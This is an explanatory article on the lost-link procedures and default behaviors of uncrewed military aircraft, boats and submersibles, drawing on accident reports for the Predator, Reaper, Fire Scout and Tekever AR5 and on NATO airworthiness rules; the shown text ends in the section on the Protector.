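# Lost-link procedures and default behaviors of uncrewed military systems

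## What a lost link is and what a machine can do about it

Lost-link procedures are the instructions an uncrewed aircraft, boat or submersible follows when its operator can no longer control it. Nearly all such vehicles depend on a connection to a human, and that connection can fail. A vehicle's default behavior is what it does without new orders, and someone has to set it beforehand. A surveillance drone usually circles or flies home. Some military drones continue their mission, and some armed ones complete an attack.

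On the morning of 14 February 2025, an alarm sounded in the control station of a Tekever AR5, a twin-engined surveillance drone flying from Lydd Airport in southern England. The backup battery unit that fed the control equipment had stopped receiving mains power. The crew connected a petrol generator, but the unit still showed no input and less than six minutes of charge. They made an urgency call to air traffic control, fetched a second battery unit from the neighboring station and began moving the plugs to it. This was slow because nobody had labelled what each plug powered. Eighteen minutes after the alarm, they had enough control to steer the aircraft, and they landed it undamaged. According to the operator's explanation, published by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025), unplugging a laptop had probably tripped a breaker on the battery unit, and resetting the breaker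 would have fixed the problem.

The AR5 had software to return it to base after a lost link, but it flew a holding pattern instead. The ground control systems were dead and the crew had lost the link, but the aircraft kept receiving a "heartbeat", a signal that only confirms that the connection exists. Its software therefore registered a working link and kept it circling, as configured. It would have continued until someone switched off the heartbeat or restored communications.

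### The link and its two directions

The command and control link is the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries an operator's orders to a vehicle (the uplink) and the vehicle's status back (the downlink). According to the American manufacturer Skydio, the downlink on a small camera drone includes live video, sensor data and telemetry (readings such as position and battery charge). A link is lost when the vehicle stops receiving orders, or the operator stops receiving its status, for longer than a set time.

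The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a lost link more broadly. Its glossary entry, which PilotsCafe's *Lost Link (LL)* reproduces, also covers a pilot who is "unable to effect control of the aircraft", whether or not the radio is working. By that definition, the crew at Lydd had a lost link from the moment their equipment failed.

Nobody can steer the aircraft without an uplink. If only the downlink is lost, the operator can still send commands but cannot see whether the aircraft has obeyed or where it is. In May 2009, a US Air Force Predator, an armed surveillance drone, went missing over Afghanistan after its operators failed to re-establish the downlink. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Predator Dropped Comm Link* reported that officials presumed it had crashed and that investigators never found out why contact was lost.

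Software on board can detect an uplink failure because orders or heartbeats stop arriving, but it can detect a downlink failure only if the ground station normally acknowledges its transmissions. If only the downlink fails, the aircraft may therefore never start its lost-link routine, and the operator may have to order it home without telemetry or switch off the ground transmitter to trigger the routine. A NASA paper, *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, accordingly treats the loss of the radio, the uplink and the downlink as different levels of severity.

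### Why links fail

Links are usually lost because of distance or terrain. The radio signals that carry video and control commands travel more or less in straight lines, so a hill or a building can block them, and beyond a certain range they are too weak to use. On an earlier AR5, direct radio reached only 3 km and the backup reached 4 km. Farther out, the aircraft relied on the mobile phone network and satellites.

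Equipment failures can also cut a link. On 17 January 2023, that earlier AR5 was flying over the English Channel for the UK Border Force when a fault in its satellite antenna cut the main link at 13:46. The aircraft turned onto a route that the operator had loaded in advance, inside airspace reserved for the flight. At about 13:48 a backup satellite channel from a different provider came online. The pilot then flew the aircraft closer to home to pick up direct radio and the phone network as well, and the main link returned at 14:16. According to the AAIB's *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2023), the system had six data links. The backup satellite channel had been on standby, and the operator said future variants would switch it on automatically whenever fewer than two links were working.

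Operators cause some lost links themselves, as with the laptop at Lydd. In its bulletin *Handheld Radio Interference* (2026), the US Department of the Interior told crews to keep handheld radios at least 12 inches from the controller of the Skydio X10, a small quadcopter, because a closer radio can disable the controller and trigger an automatic return. Skydio warns that the controller also shuts down at 50 °C, after which the drone follows its lost-connection settings.

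Jamming deliberately drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. The jammer often has an advantage because it is closer to the receiver than the transmitter is. In open space a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a one-watt jammer 1 km from a drone reaches the drone's receiver a hundred times more strongly than a one-watt transmitter 10 km away. Directional antennas and frequency hopping partly offset this advantage. A drone flying toward a defended target moves away from its operator and toward the enemy's jammers, so the link is most likely to break near the end of the flight, when it matters most for an attack.

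### Losing the link and losing navigation

Satellite navigation (GPS or a similar system) is a separate radio service from the command link and has its own receiver, so either can fail while the other works. Most return routines rely on the aircraft still being able to determine its position. A drone that has lost only its link can therefore fly home alone, while one that has lost only satellite navigation can often be brought back by a pilot watching the video.

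Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real, such as satellite navigation signals that give a false position. It can be worse than jamming, because software can react when a jammed receiver gives no position. If the receiver gives a wrong position instead, the return routine may fly the aircraft to the wrong place while every indicator looks normal.

From the ground it can be hard to tell a navigation failure from a lost link. On 11 December 2025 an experimental fixed-wing drone on a test flight over Salisbury Plain, a military training area in England, flew out through its geofence, the electronic boundary meant to contain it. The AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) describes the event as a loss of command and control. But after checking that the aircraft was not over a populated area, the operator ordered it to end its flight, and the order evidently got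 through, because the aircraft dived into the ground. The fault was in the navigation module, which also contained the logic for switching to GPS if visual navigation failed, so the fallback failed too.

Designers deal with this by ordering the defaults so that each fallback needs less information than the one before. PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, tries to return if it has a valid position and a home point. If it has only an estimate of its local movement, it lands. If it has no position estimate, it descends, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. In this last case, a fixed-wing aircraft first circles at a constant bank angle for a set time, in case the position comes back.

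The X10 can also navigate by its cameras, so it can keep flying if either GPS or the cameras fail. If both fail, it holds its altitude by air pressure but drifts, and if it then loses the link too, it lands where it is. For the X10D variant, Skydio (2026) also describes a return by compass, in which the drone flies in a direction the operator chose beforehand instead of landing on the spot. This return is less accurate, since a crosswind of 5 meters per second could push the drone 3 km off course in ten minutes.

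### What the software does, step by step

The X10 is a convenient example because its maker publishes the settings. The pilot first monitors the health of the link, which the controller displays. The earliest signs of trouble are poorer video and a lag in the controls. When these appear, Skydio (2024) advises the pilot to fly closer or move clear of whatever is blocking the signal.

The link timeout is the delay between the last good signal and the start of the default behavior. During this delay, an X10 under manual control stops and hovers, while one flying an automatic task, such as circling a point, continues the task. The operator can set the wait before return from 10 to 180 seconds, and the factory setting is 10.

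PX4 splits this delay into two settings. The first is how long the radio control signal must be missing before the software counts it as lost. It has to be short because the aircraft keeps following the last stick position it received until that time runs out. At 15 meters per second, the aircraft flies 15 meters on an outdated command for every second of delay. The second setting is how long the aircraft then holds before it acts on the loss. This can be longer, especially on long flights, so that a brief dropout does not end the mission.

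The timeout has no correct value because people want different things from it. In a setup sheet for the X2D, an earlier drone, Skydio (2023) recommended a wait of only five seconds, so that the drone keeps moving and is "not an easy target". The sheet also sets the camera to face away from home on the return flight, to keep watching the enemy. Air traffic controllers would prefer a pause. In *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a student project for the research organization MITRE, Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues (2012) built a simulation to examine whether a controller recognizes a lost link before the aircraft makes its first unexpected turn. They noted that procedures differed among manufacturers and operators, which made the turn harder to predict.

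While the timer runs, the aircraft tries to reconnect on the same channel or on a spare one, as happened over the English Channel in 2023. If that fails, it enters the default behavior. The X10 climbs to a preset height and flies straight to a home point. If the operator hasn't set one, it goes to the last place where it tracked a subject, or to its takeoff point if there is no such place. It hovers there for a time and then lands. The operator chooses the height, the speed, the direction the camera faces, the length of the hover and whether to land at all, and can have the drone hover in place instead of returning. The height needs the most care because the drone cannot avoid obstacles at night without its special lights.

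Larger aircraft carry a lost-link profile, loaded before or during a mission, that sets the route, heights, waiting points and end action to use if the link is lost. The AR5's profile can combine a hold, a route back that the operator has agreed with air traffic control, and an automatic landing if the link does not return. The operator can update the route in flight as weather and traffic change.

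The last step is to hand control back. On PX4 the pilot usually has to select a new flight mode, since moving the sticks during the initial hold does not override the routine. The crew also has to notice that the link has returned. Defense Daily's *Air Force Predator Crash Linked To Lost Datalink* (2017) reported that a Predator on a combat support mission in March 2016 lost its datalink and later regained it, but the ground station did not alert the crew, and the aircraft crashed.

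This sequence assumes that only the link has failed. On 9 April 2026, a US Navy MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance aircraft, was over the Persian Gulf when it broadcast the transponder code for a lost link and then the code for a general emergency. It descended from 52,000 to 9,500 feet in just under 15 minutes before its signal vanished, and the Navy confirmed a crash. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Confirms MQ-4C Triton Crash* (2026) described equipment failure as more likely than jamming, though the cause was still unknown. If a wider failure caused the link loss, no lost-link profile could have saved the aircraft.

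A drone may stop responding to its pilot for reasons other than a lost link. In March 2026 a Norwegian Coast Guard drone in Harstad harbor accelerated, stopped responding to commands and flew into a building. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on military aviation incident involving a Skyranger drone* (2026) attributed the loss of control to a combination of environmental effects, for which the drone had not been sufficiently tested.

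### The possible defaults

Seven behaviors cover most of what uncrewed vehicles do after a lost link. Many profiles string several of them together.

| Default behavior | What it needs to work | What it protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (hover, circle or hold position) | Spare fuel or battery; a way to stay in one area | The mission, if the link soon returns | Running out of power far from home; being an easy target |
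| Return | A position, a destination, a clear route and enough energy | The vehicle and the data on board | Abandoning the mission; hitting obstacles; showing an enemy the launch site |
| Land at once | A usable surface below | Other air traffic | Coming down on water, a road or enemy ground |
| End the flight deliberately | A cutoff that works despite the original fault; empty ground below | People and aircraft outside the flight area | Certain or near-certain loss of the vehicle; injury to anyone underneath |
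| Continue the mission | A complete plan on board; navigation that survives jamming | The mission | Acting on outdated orders that nobody can cancel |
| Finish an attack on a chosen target | An operator's choice before the loss; target lock (software that follows the marked object) or fixed coordinates | The attack, against jamming near the target | Striking after the situation has changed; the lock slipping to another object |
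| Search for a new target | Sensors and software that recognize targets; limits on area and time | The weapon's usefulness with no link at all | Striking something that no human chose |

US policy treats a weapon that completes an attack on a target chosen by an operator as semi-autonomous, and one that selects and engages targets by itself as autonomous.

The PX4 manual ranks the software's responses from mildest to most severe: ignore, warn, hold, return, land, stop the motors, terminate the flight. When several alarms go off together, the software takes the most severe of the actions set for them. If it is set to return when manual control is lost and to land when the ground station is lost, losing both makes the aircraft land. The ranking reflects how drastically each action interrupts the flight, which is sensible for a camera drone but not for an armed one. Ignoring a lost link is the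 mildest action, but on an armed aircraft already on its way to a target, it could be the one that kills somebody. It is also technically the easiest default to set up, since PX4 lets users switch off the reaction to a lost link altogether or only in selected flight modes.

Ending the flight is the most drastic response. The FAA's definition, reproduced in 123ATC's *Flight Termination*, reserves it for an unrecoverable lost link, a loss of control or another failure that endangers the flight. PX4 ships with the function disabled for several kinds of failure, so a user has to enable it.

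### Why "stop" is rarely an option

A ground robot can brake and stand still, though it may block a road or be captured. Most other vehicles have no equivalent option, and an aircraft that waits must still come down somewhere eventually. A fixed-wing aircraft needs forward speed to stay up, so PX4's hold mode makes it fly in circles. A quadcopter can hover, but hovering drains the battery. An X10 set to hover keeps trying to reconnect until its charge runs low, and then it has to return or land.

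A boat with its engine off stays afloat but drifts with the current. A one-knot current carries it 24 nautical miles (44 km) in a day, perhaps across a shipping lane or onto a hostile shore. Holding position takes power and working navigation, and the vehicle has to do it without help.

A submersible can surface, where radio and satellite navigation work again. But on the surface it is visible and passing ships can hit it, and under ice it may not be able to surface at all. Because radio hardly penetrates water, a submersible is out of contact for most of its working life. If a timer made it surface after ten seconds without a signal, the X10's factory setting, every dive would end almost as soon as it began.

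## Predator, Reaper and Fire Scout: return-to-base routines and their failures

Two crews usually share each flight of the MQ-9 Reaper, as they did with its smaller predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator, which the US Air Force retired in 2018. A crew at the airfield handles takeoff and landing over a direct radio link. Once the aircraft has climbed and passed its checks, a distant crew, usually in the United States, takes over by satellite, flies the mission, and then hands the aircraft back for landing. The satellite relay adds a delay of a second or more, which hardly matters at 15,000 feet but is dangerous just above a runway. Each crew has a pilot and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras.

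The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a Predator lost in July 2011 describes a typical flight. The local crew took off in Afghanistan at 00:57 UTC and handed the aircraft over seven minutes later. The flight was to last 22 hours, and the crew on duty when the link failed that evening was the fifth to fly it. After so many handovers, a pilot may depend on a lost-link profile that someone else wrote hours earlier for a different location and fuel level.

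### Loading, changing and ending the profile

The Air Force calls the lost-link profile the "emergency mission", and the pilot flying the mission enters it. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a 2023 Reaper crash at Kanoya, Japan, describes how the flight computer uses it. If the uplink is still missing when the link timeout ends, the computer checks the aircraft's altitude. If the aircraft is too low, it first climbs toward a waypoint on a preset heading, usually that of the runway. Once it is high enough, it follows the profile, which normally takes it back toward its base. It waits there until the local crew can pick it up by direct radio and land it.

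Meanwhile, the remote crew works through a checklist. In 2011, the Predator checklist included muting the command link, which should start the routine when only the downlink has failed.

When the uplink returns, the computer cancels all of its lost-link steps. If the pilot was flying by hand before the link was lost, the aircraft immediately responds to the controls again, wherever they are set. Several of the crashes described below began when the link returned.

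Crews can rewrite the lost-link profile in flight, and they sometimes deliberately cut the link so that the aircraft follows it. In December 2014 a Reaper's generator failed, leaving it on battery power. According to the US Air Force, the crew programmed a route to an emergency landing crew and then switched off the satellite link to save electricity. The aircraft got close enough for the local crew to take control, but by then the battery was too weak for a safe landing, and the crew ditched it in the mountains on a supervisor's orders.

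An outdated or badly updated lost-link profile can also cause the loss of an aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a Reaper that was running out of battery power in September 2023. Its crew planned to crash it into the sea beside a US vessel and set it to circle there, but then the battery died, cutting the link. Investigators concluded that the crew could have saved the aircraft at any point before that by setting the profile to return to base.

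### The Shadow's holding and ditch point

*RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a short document apparently written for an application to fly in US airspace, describes the lost-link routine of the Army's RQ-7B Shadow, a much smaller reconnaissance drone weighing about 375 pounds (170 kg). After 15 seconds without a link, the Shadow flies straight to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" and circles there at 2,000 feet above the ground, or lower if its mission was lower. If the link has not returned after an hour, the aircraft stops its engine and opens a parachute instead of landing.

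The parachute system works only between 500 and 2,000 feet, so the aircraft has to wait inside that band. The engine stops first because a turning propeller could damage the parachute. The crew loads the sequence before launch, so those responsible for the airspace can know where the aircraft will wait and roughly where it will come down. If the crew loses only its voice radio, it sends the aircraft to the same point and holds it there while trying to restore contact.

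A one-hour wait gives the crew time to repair a ground station or move an antenna. If the link is still down when the hour is up, an otherwise healthy aircraft comes down by parachute. The waiting point therefore has to be over ground where such a landing is acceptable, which is easier to arrange on a training range than in a war. In war, an enemy who learns of a fixed waiting point also knows where to look for the aircraft, a danger that became prominent after an RQ-170 surveillance drone came down in Iran in 2011.

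The document has a separate instruction for a "fly-away", an aircraft that departs on its own, which requires the crew to give air traffic control the last known position, direction, altitude and remaining fuel time. Others needed roughly the same information to deal with the two runaway aircraft described below, though neither was a Shadow.

### Predators that did not come back

In spring 2009, crews lost contact with two Predators over Afghanistan within a month. On 20 April, a Texas Air National Guard crew lost the downlink from one carrying a Hellfire missile and could not restore it. Searchers found the wreckage the next day, downwind of the last reported position. The US Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009) attributes the crash to a catastrophic electrical failure, most likely a short circuit along the 28-volt power lines. The electrical failure that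 cut the link also left the aircraft unable to fly its return-to-base routine.

The other aircraft, lost on 13 May, is the missing Predator mentioned earlier. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) rules out weather, icing, the crew, fuel starvation and maintenance as causes. The aircraft did not get back to base, and nobody knows whether it started to return.

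The July 2011 loss is more informative because investigators had good data up to the last second. The Predator was flying level in clear weather about 20 nautical miles from the local crew's antenna. At 19:53 UTC the picture froze. The distant crew ran its checklist, asked air traffic control three minutes later to look for the aircraft on radar, and after twelve minutes asked the local crew to try direct radio. Nobody found it. The aircraft had a profile loaded but never began to fly it, according to the manufacturer, General Atomics. The company's engineers thought that a single catastrophic failure had most likely cut the link and the flight controls together. They listed several parts whose failure alone could do this, including the power board and the flight computer board in the primary control module, the unit at the center of the aircraft's electronics.

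A Predator that lost all electrical power also stopped broadcasting its position, because most large drones of that period had no backup battery for the transponder. *War zones*, a 2014 *Washington Post* investigation based on military accident records, described a Predator that vanished 20 minutes after leaving Kandahar in November 2009. Searchers gave up after two days. Five weeks later, troops came across the wreck seven miles from the base, and investigators traced the crash to a short-circuited alternator cable.

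Other failures can also prevent an aircraft from completing the routine. On 5 June 2011 a Predator supporting troops under fire was flying in cloud near thunderstorms when its satellite link failed. About 90 seconds later the crew received a brief burst of data. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board Report* concludes that lightning had struck the aircraft, and that intermittent data after the loss showed it out of control and falling fast. In June 2015 another Predator lost fuel pressure, caught fire, lost its link and then went into an uncontrolled descent, according to the US Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation*.

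Crews lost contact with two more Predators within two weeks in 2017, both at about 13,000 feet on combat support missions in the Middle East and Central Asia region. On 4 September, a new crew lost both video and control about a minute after taking its seats. The aircraft should then have flown its lost-link profile. Controllers searched by radar around its last known position and along the profile's route, and the crew asked a nearby fighter to look, but no one could identify the Predator. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the cause as a lost link followed by an inability to restore it "for unknown reasons". The most one can conclude is that the aircraft either did not execute its routine or did not get far with it.

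The military recovered the wreck of the aircraft lost on 21 August, and a US Air Force report of the same title, by a board under the same officer, attributes the loss to a failure of the primary control module. Mechanics had installed that module six days before the loss, after the previous one malfunctioned in routine checks. There was no sign that the aircraft had tried to fly its profile. The September aircraft may have failed in the same way, but nobody can test this without its wreckage.

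In each of these cases, the backup shared parts with the system it was backing up. The Predator had one engine and one alternator, and its designers kept it light and cheap. Frank Pace of General Atomics told the Post that in the early years people expected to lose the aircraft to enemy fire anyway, so they did not want to pay for duplicate systems. A lost-link routine on such an aircraft protects against a bad radio connection but not a failed computer.

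A lost-link routine is more likely to work when the fault is on the ground, but it can still fail. On 21 July 2008, a control station lost power while its crews were flying three Predators over Afghanistan, and every screen went black. When power returned several minutes later, the pilots found two of the aircraft circling as programmed and regained control of them. The third had disappeared and did not come back.

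### Healthy aircraft on the wrong course

A drone that keeps flying but ignores its return routine can reach places where it should not be. On 13 September 2009, the crew of an armed Reaper lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it flew on toward Tajikistan. The US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* said only that a crewed aircraft had taken "proactive measures" to bring the Reaper down before it left Afghan airspace. A spokesman quoted in Air & Space Magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said the order came after the crew had tried every way to regain control. According to the magazine, this was the first time a pilot had to shoot down a runaway drone.

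Military documents published by WikiLeaks a year later gave more details. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield hit the Reaper's engine with a Sidewinder missile. The Reaper's controller then regained the link at the last minute and steered the crippled aircraft into a remote mountainside. This was an accepted way to dispose of a failing drone. The Post found six cases between 2006 and 2012 in which pilots did this after engine trouble, because crashing into an empty peak was safer than attempting a landing that might fail near people.

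None of these accounts explains why the Reaper did not turn back. Its engine and flight controls were evidently working, unlike those of the Predators that crashed. Either it did not execute its return-to-base routine, or its onboard profile was wrong and sent it the wrong way.

On 2 August 2010, an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, was on a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland, when its operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after takeoff. It should have returned to base, but it flew northwest for 20 nautical miles (about 23 miles) and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* placed it about 40 miles from the city. The operators switched to another control station, regained control after about 20 minutes and flew the helicopter home.

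The Navy told FlightGlobal (2010) that the helicopter did not follow its programmed procedures because of a "software anomaly". The Navy restricted the helicopters' operations and wrote a software change. It also pointed out that the fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours without a similar incident. That is some reassurance about ordinary flight, but the faulty code mattered only after a lost link, so most of those hours probably did not test it.

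Operators saved the Fire Scout by switching to a second control station. The aircraft could still receive orders, so they needed only a working transmitter. The Reaper's crew did not regain control until after the missile had hit the aircraft.

### When the link comes back

Regaining a lost link close to the ground can be more dangerous than losing it. In April 2015 a Predator lost its uplink while accelerating for takeoff, and its software tried to complete the takeoff automatically. The sensor operator was slow to carry out the emergency procedure. During the delay the uplink returned briefly and delivered the pilot's right-rudder command, which swung the aircraft across the runway. The link then failed again, and the Predator ran onto rough ground, tearing off its landing gear and tail surfaces. The US Air Force judged that a successful automatic takeoff was highly unlikely after the rudder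 command.

The Predator crash of March 2016 involved much the same failure at altitude, with a ground station that did not alert the crew that the link had returned. Air Combat Command dates the crash to 8 March and traces it to a locked-up control rack and a lost downlink. The crew switched to the second seat's controls, where the throttle was at idle. Both links returned, but the downlink dropped out again about five seconds later. According to the US Air Force, the crew believed that the aircraft had lost both links and was flying its lost-link profile. But the uplink was working, which had switched that routine off, so the engine stayed at idle and the aircraft descended until it hit the ground.

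Links are vulnerable at runways partly because other drones operate there. In May 2017 a Reaper on final approach lost its downlink and crashed. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Released* attributes this to unintentional interference from another Reaper, which was transmitting at high power on the ground. On 24 September 2020, at Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, a Reaper was rolling out after landing when another unit's crew tried to launch a different aircraft on the same frequency. The landing Reaper lost its uplink and began to turn left. According to Air Combat Command, its lost-link software then went to full power to take off again, as designed. This was the wrong response for an aircraft already turning off the runway, and the Reaper left the runway and suffered catastrophic damage.

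The same rule had a different outcome in the accident at Kanoya Air Base on 22 August 2023. The local crew had taken over the Reaper about 16 minutes earlier. The pilot planned to use the automatic landing system, but the aircraft was too high on the approach, so he landed it manually, and the events that followed took 33 seconds.

| Time (UTC) | What the aircraft did | What happened in the control station |
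|---|---|---|
| 02:02:11 | Touched down normally and began to slow | The pilot moved the throttle lever to ground idle |
| 02:02:14 | Lost the uplink, went to full power and began a go-around (an abandoned landing) | A loud beep, a red warning and a switch from daylight to infrared picture |
| 02:02:23 | Lifted off | The lever was still at ground idle |
| 02:02:29 | Regained the uplink and cut its power to match the lever | The pilot had control again |
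| 02:02:33 | Reached its highest point and stalled (its wings lost lift) | The lever was still at ground idle |
| 02:02:40 | Continued to fall | The pilot pushed the lever fully forward and commanded a steep climb, which made the stall worse |
| 02:02:44 | Hit the runway, then veered off and struck a light box | The pilot braked and shut down the engine |

Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force wrote off the aircraft, at a cost of $21.5 million. The default lost-link routine was making the aircraft climb away while the crew's controls were still set for a landing. When the link returned, the aircraft followed the controls.

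Reaper crews have a standard procedure for an automatic go-around. The pilot either pushes the throttle to full power, so that the aircraft receives the right command when the link returns, or switches off the ground antenna, so that the link cannot return and the software keeps flying the aircraft. The sensor operator is supposed to check the settings. At Kanoya, the crew noticed that the aircraft was going around but did not realize that it was following its lost-link routine. The cockpit recording shows that the pilot, who had more than 1,500 hours on the Reaper, knew he could disconnect the antenna.

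The investigating officer named two causes, the loss of the uplink and the crew's failure to carry out and check the go-around. He also noted that a damaged antenna cable, which mechanics had replaced ten days earlier, had forced the crew to use a less suitable antenna setup, and that the fiber-optic connection on the ground was degraded. The link had given the crew trouble every day of its deployment.

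The finding is fair but incomplete, because it does not include the handover rule among the causes. The software passed control to a lever set at idle while the aircraft was climbing just above a runway, and the aircraft stalled four seconds later. If the Reaper had been landing automatically when the link failed, the returning uplink would not have restored the lever's setting. A deliberate handover step like the one on PX4 would probably have prevented this crash, though it would delay a pilot who needs control immediately in an emergency. The Air Force had relied on a checklist item to prevent the problem, and a trained crew missed it.

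### How often crashes involve a lost link

The best-known figure comes from the Post's 2014 investigation, which found that links had failed or dropped out in more than a quarter of the worst crashes. Its reporters obtained more than 50,000 pages of records and counted 418 major crashes of US military drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013. Of these, 194 were Class A, the most severe category, which then meant a destroyed aircraft or at least $2 million in damage. If "worst" means Class A, links failed or dropped out in at least 49 crashes.

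The "more than a quarter" figure covers links lost around the time of a crash, whatever the reason, so it is too high as an estimate of crashes that a lost link caused. It would include the Predator that crashed in April 2009 because of a short circuit. The figure is also a poor measure of how well the routines work, because it leaves out lost links that ended safely, which were common. Most outages lasted a few seconds, and pilots told investigators that they began to worry only when one went on for several minutes.

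The Predator had 13.7 Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours in its first dozen years and 4.79 from 2009 on. The Reaper had 3.17 over the five years before the article, compared with 1.96 for the F-16 fighter. The Post did not break down the one-in-four share by model, but if it held for the Reaper too, a severe accident with a lost link happened roughly once in about 125,000 flight hours.

Drone Wars UK's *Accidents Will Happen* (2019) lists 254 crashes of large military drones worldwide from 2009 to 2018, with some information on the cause for 56% of them. The causes include lost links, engine failure, weather and pilot error, but the summary gives no figure for lost links. Most of the known causes come from American reports, so the data contain little information about other countries' drones.

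Electrical and mechanical trouble seems to have been the larger problem for the Reaper. Twenty large Air Force drones had Class A accidents in 2015, the worst year up to then. HeraldNet's *More U.S. military drones crashing than ever as new problems emerge* describes a series of sudden power failures that investigators had traced to a faulty starter-generator. Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported ten Reaper mishaps in fiscal 2023, the most in a decade.

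Current figures are scarce because the investigations are slow. The Air Force appointed the Kanoya board nine months after the crash, and the board worked until May 2025. Among five Reaper losses between August 2023 and August 2025 with published findings, only the Kanoya crash had a lost link as a cause. In the September 2023 case, the link failed because the battery failed. The US Air Force attributed a November 2023 loss to a fuel control unit and an August 2025 loss to chafed wiring. Five cases are too few to calculate a rate, and they are not a random sample.

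The fifth, from December 2024, shows how the counting can mislead. A coupling failed and the Reaper lost thrust. Its crew worked on the problem for 16 minutes, shut down the engine and guided the aircraft down to the sea. The US Air Force recorded the loss of the link at 17:23:02, when the aircraft was about to hit the water. The Post's measure would still count this as a crash in which the link was lost.

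## Airworthiness and air traffic rules for lost links

Most of the Predators and Reapers that crashed after losing their links were flying over war zones, with few airliners nearby. When a drone shares the sky with civilian traffic, its lost-link routine also affects other pilots and air traffic controllers. Airworthiness rules govern how engineers build the aircraft, its control station and its link, while air traffic rules cover what controllers do when the link fails.

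A type certificate is an official finding that an aircraft design meets safety requirements. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is fit to fly. Armed forces usually certify their own aircraft through a military authority. International civil aviation rules do not bind these forces, but civil authorities can restrict where their drones fly. *Certified Category UAS*, guidance from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), warns that a military drone with poorer navigation than civil aircraft may face airspace restrictions and detours.

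In the United States, large military drones fly among civil traffic under a Certificate of Waiver or Authorization, which the FAA grants for a particular operation. It may require a chase plane or airspace closed to other aircraft. Certifying the drones is a way to avoid these case-by-case arrangements, and it also addresses the risks behind them, midair collisions and crashes onto people.

### What NATO requires of the link

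The main airworthiness code for large military drones is NATO's *STANAG 4671*. It applies to fixed-wing drones with a maximum takeoff weight of 150 to 20,000 kg that regularly fly in airspace open to other traffic. If one country's authority certifies a drone under the code, other NATO countries that have ratified the code should give the drone streamlined approval to fly in their airspace.

NATO's airworthiness code for uncrewed aircraft adapts the European civil code for small airplanes and adds new parts on the command link and the control station. In 2007 FlightGlobal reported that its drafters hoped to issue it that November, but the first edition did not appear until September 2009. The current edition, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), is the third.

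The first edition requires the manufacturer to establish a strategy for link loss, have the certifying authority approve it and describe it in the flight manual. The aircraft must automatically try to regain the link within a reasonably short time. The crew must get a distinct sound and a visual signal when the link fails completely. An alert alone may not be enough, as the Reaper crash at Kanoya showed.

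In its guidance on compliance, NATO adds that the aircraft should store its lost-link route on board and try to link with any available control station, not only the original one. The control station should also keep estimating the aircraft's position from the mission plan, the progress before the loss and the lost-link strategy, and display the estimate. Searchers could use it to see where a healthy aircraft ought to be, but it would be of little use if the aircraft never began its lost-link routine.

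The provision requires every drone to have an "emergency recovery capability" but doesn't prescribe a particular default behavior. The capability can be a means of ending the flight, a procedure that protects people on the ground, or both. The guidance lists three acceptable procedures: flying to a site where a crash is unlikely to kill anyone, returning home to regain the link, and circling a set point. Two certified drones that lose their links in the same place could therefore behave quite differently.

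The emergency capability must work at every speed and altitude the aircraft can reach and in the worst weather the aircraft is built for. If the capability needs electricity, it must draw on the most reliable supply on board and switch to the battery when the generators fail. This rule addresses the Predator's electrical failures but not its computer failures. Manufacturers may not meet the requirement by blowing up the whole aircraft in flight.

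Other provisions aim to prevent the loss in the first place:

- No single failure in the link's architecture may lead to a hazardous or worse event.
- The flight manual must give the link's range at different altitudes and its time delay.
- The control station must monitor the link continuously. It must warn the crew before terrain or distance breaks the link, or before the aircraft banks so far that its own structure blocks the antenna.
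- When a crew switches from one link to another, the old one should stay connected until the new one has confirmed control, unless the manufacturer can show that a gap is safe.

For automatic landings, the code requires that the aircraft be able to go around automatically above a "decision point", the height below which it might hit the ground during the maneuver. This requirement might not have covered the Kanoya landing, which the pilot flew by hand. According to DASA, the third edition excludes designs that a pilot must steer manually in normal flight.

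NATO has separate codes for other types, including STANAG 4702 for rotary-wing drones and STANAG 4703 for fixed-wing drones under 150 kg. Requirements are less strict for drones that would do less harm in a crash. NATO's *Draft STANAG 4738*, for light drones that take off vertically, lets authorities relax some requirements for aircraft that would strike with less than 66 joules, roughly the energy of a 1 kg object dropped from 7 meters. European military authorities have also begun to treat drones as a separate category. The October 2022 edition of the European Defence Agency's *The European Military Airworthiness Basic Framework Document (BFD)* introduced essential requirements for them.

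DASA, the Australian military aviation authority, accepts STANAG 4671 as a basis for certification, but noted around 2021 that designers and authorities had not used it much and that it lacked a proven safety record. DASA adds its own requirements, including a flight recorder on the aircraft, because a recorder in the control station receives no data after the link fails. Data from an onboard recorder might have explained some of the Predator losses.

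### Protector and Euro Hawk

Britain's Protector is a version of the MQ-9B, the successor to the Reaper. General Atomics designed the MQ-9B from the start to meet NATO's airworthiness code, STANAG 4671, and to take off and land automatically. In 2025 Britain's Military Aviation Authority gave the Protector a military type certificate, which allows it to fly over populated areas. Under STANAG 4671, an authority must approve an aircraft's lost-link strategy before certifying it, so handling link loss was a design requirement for the Protector.

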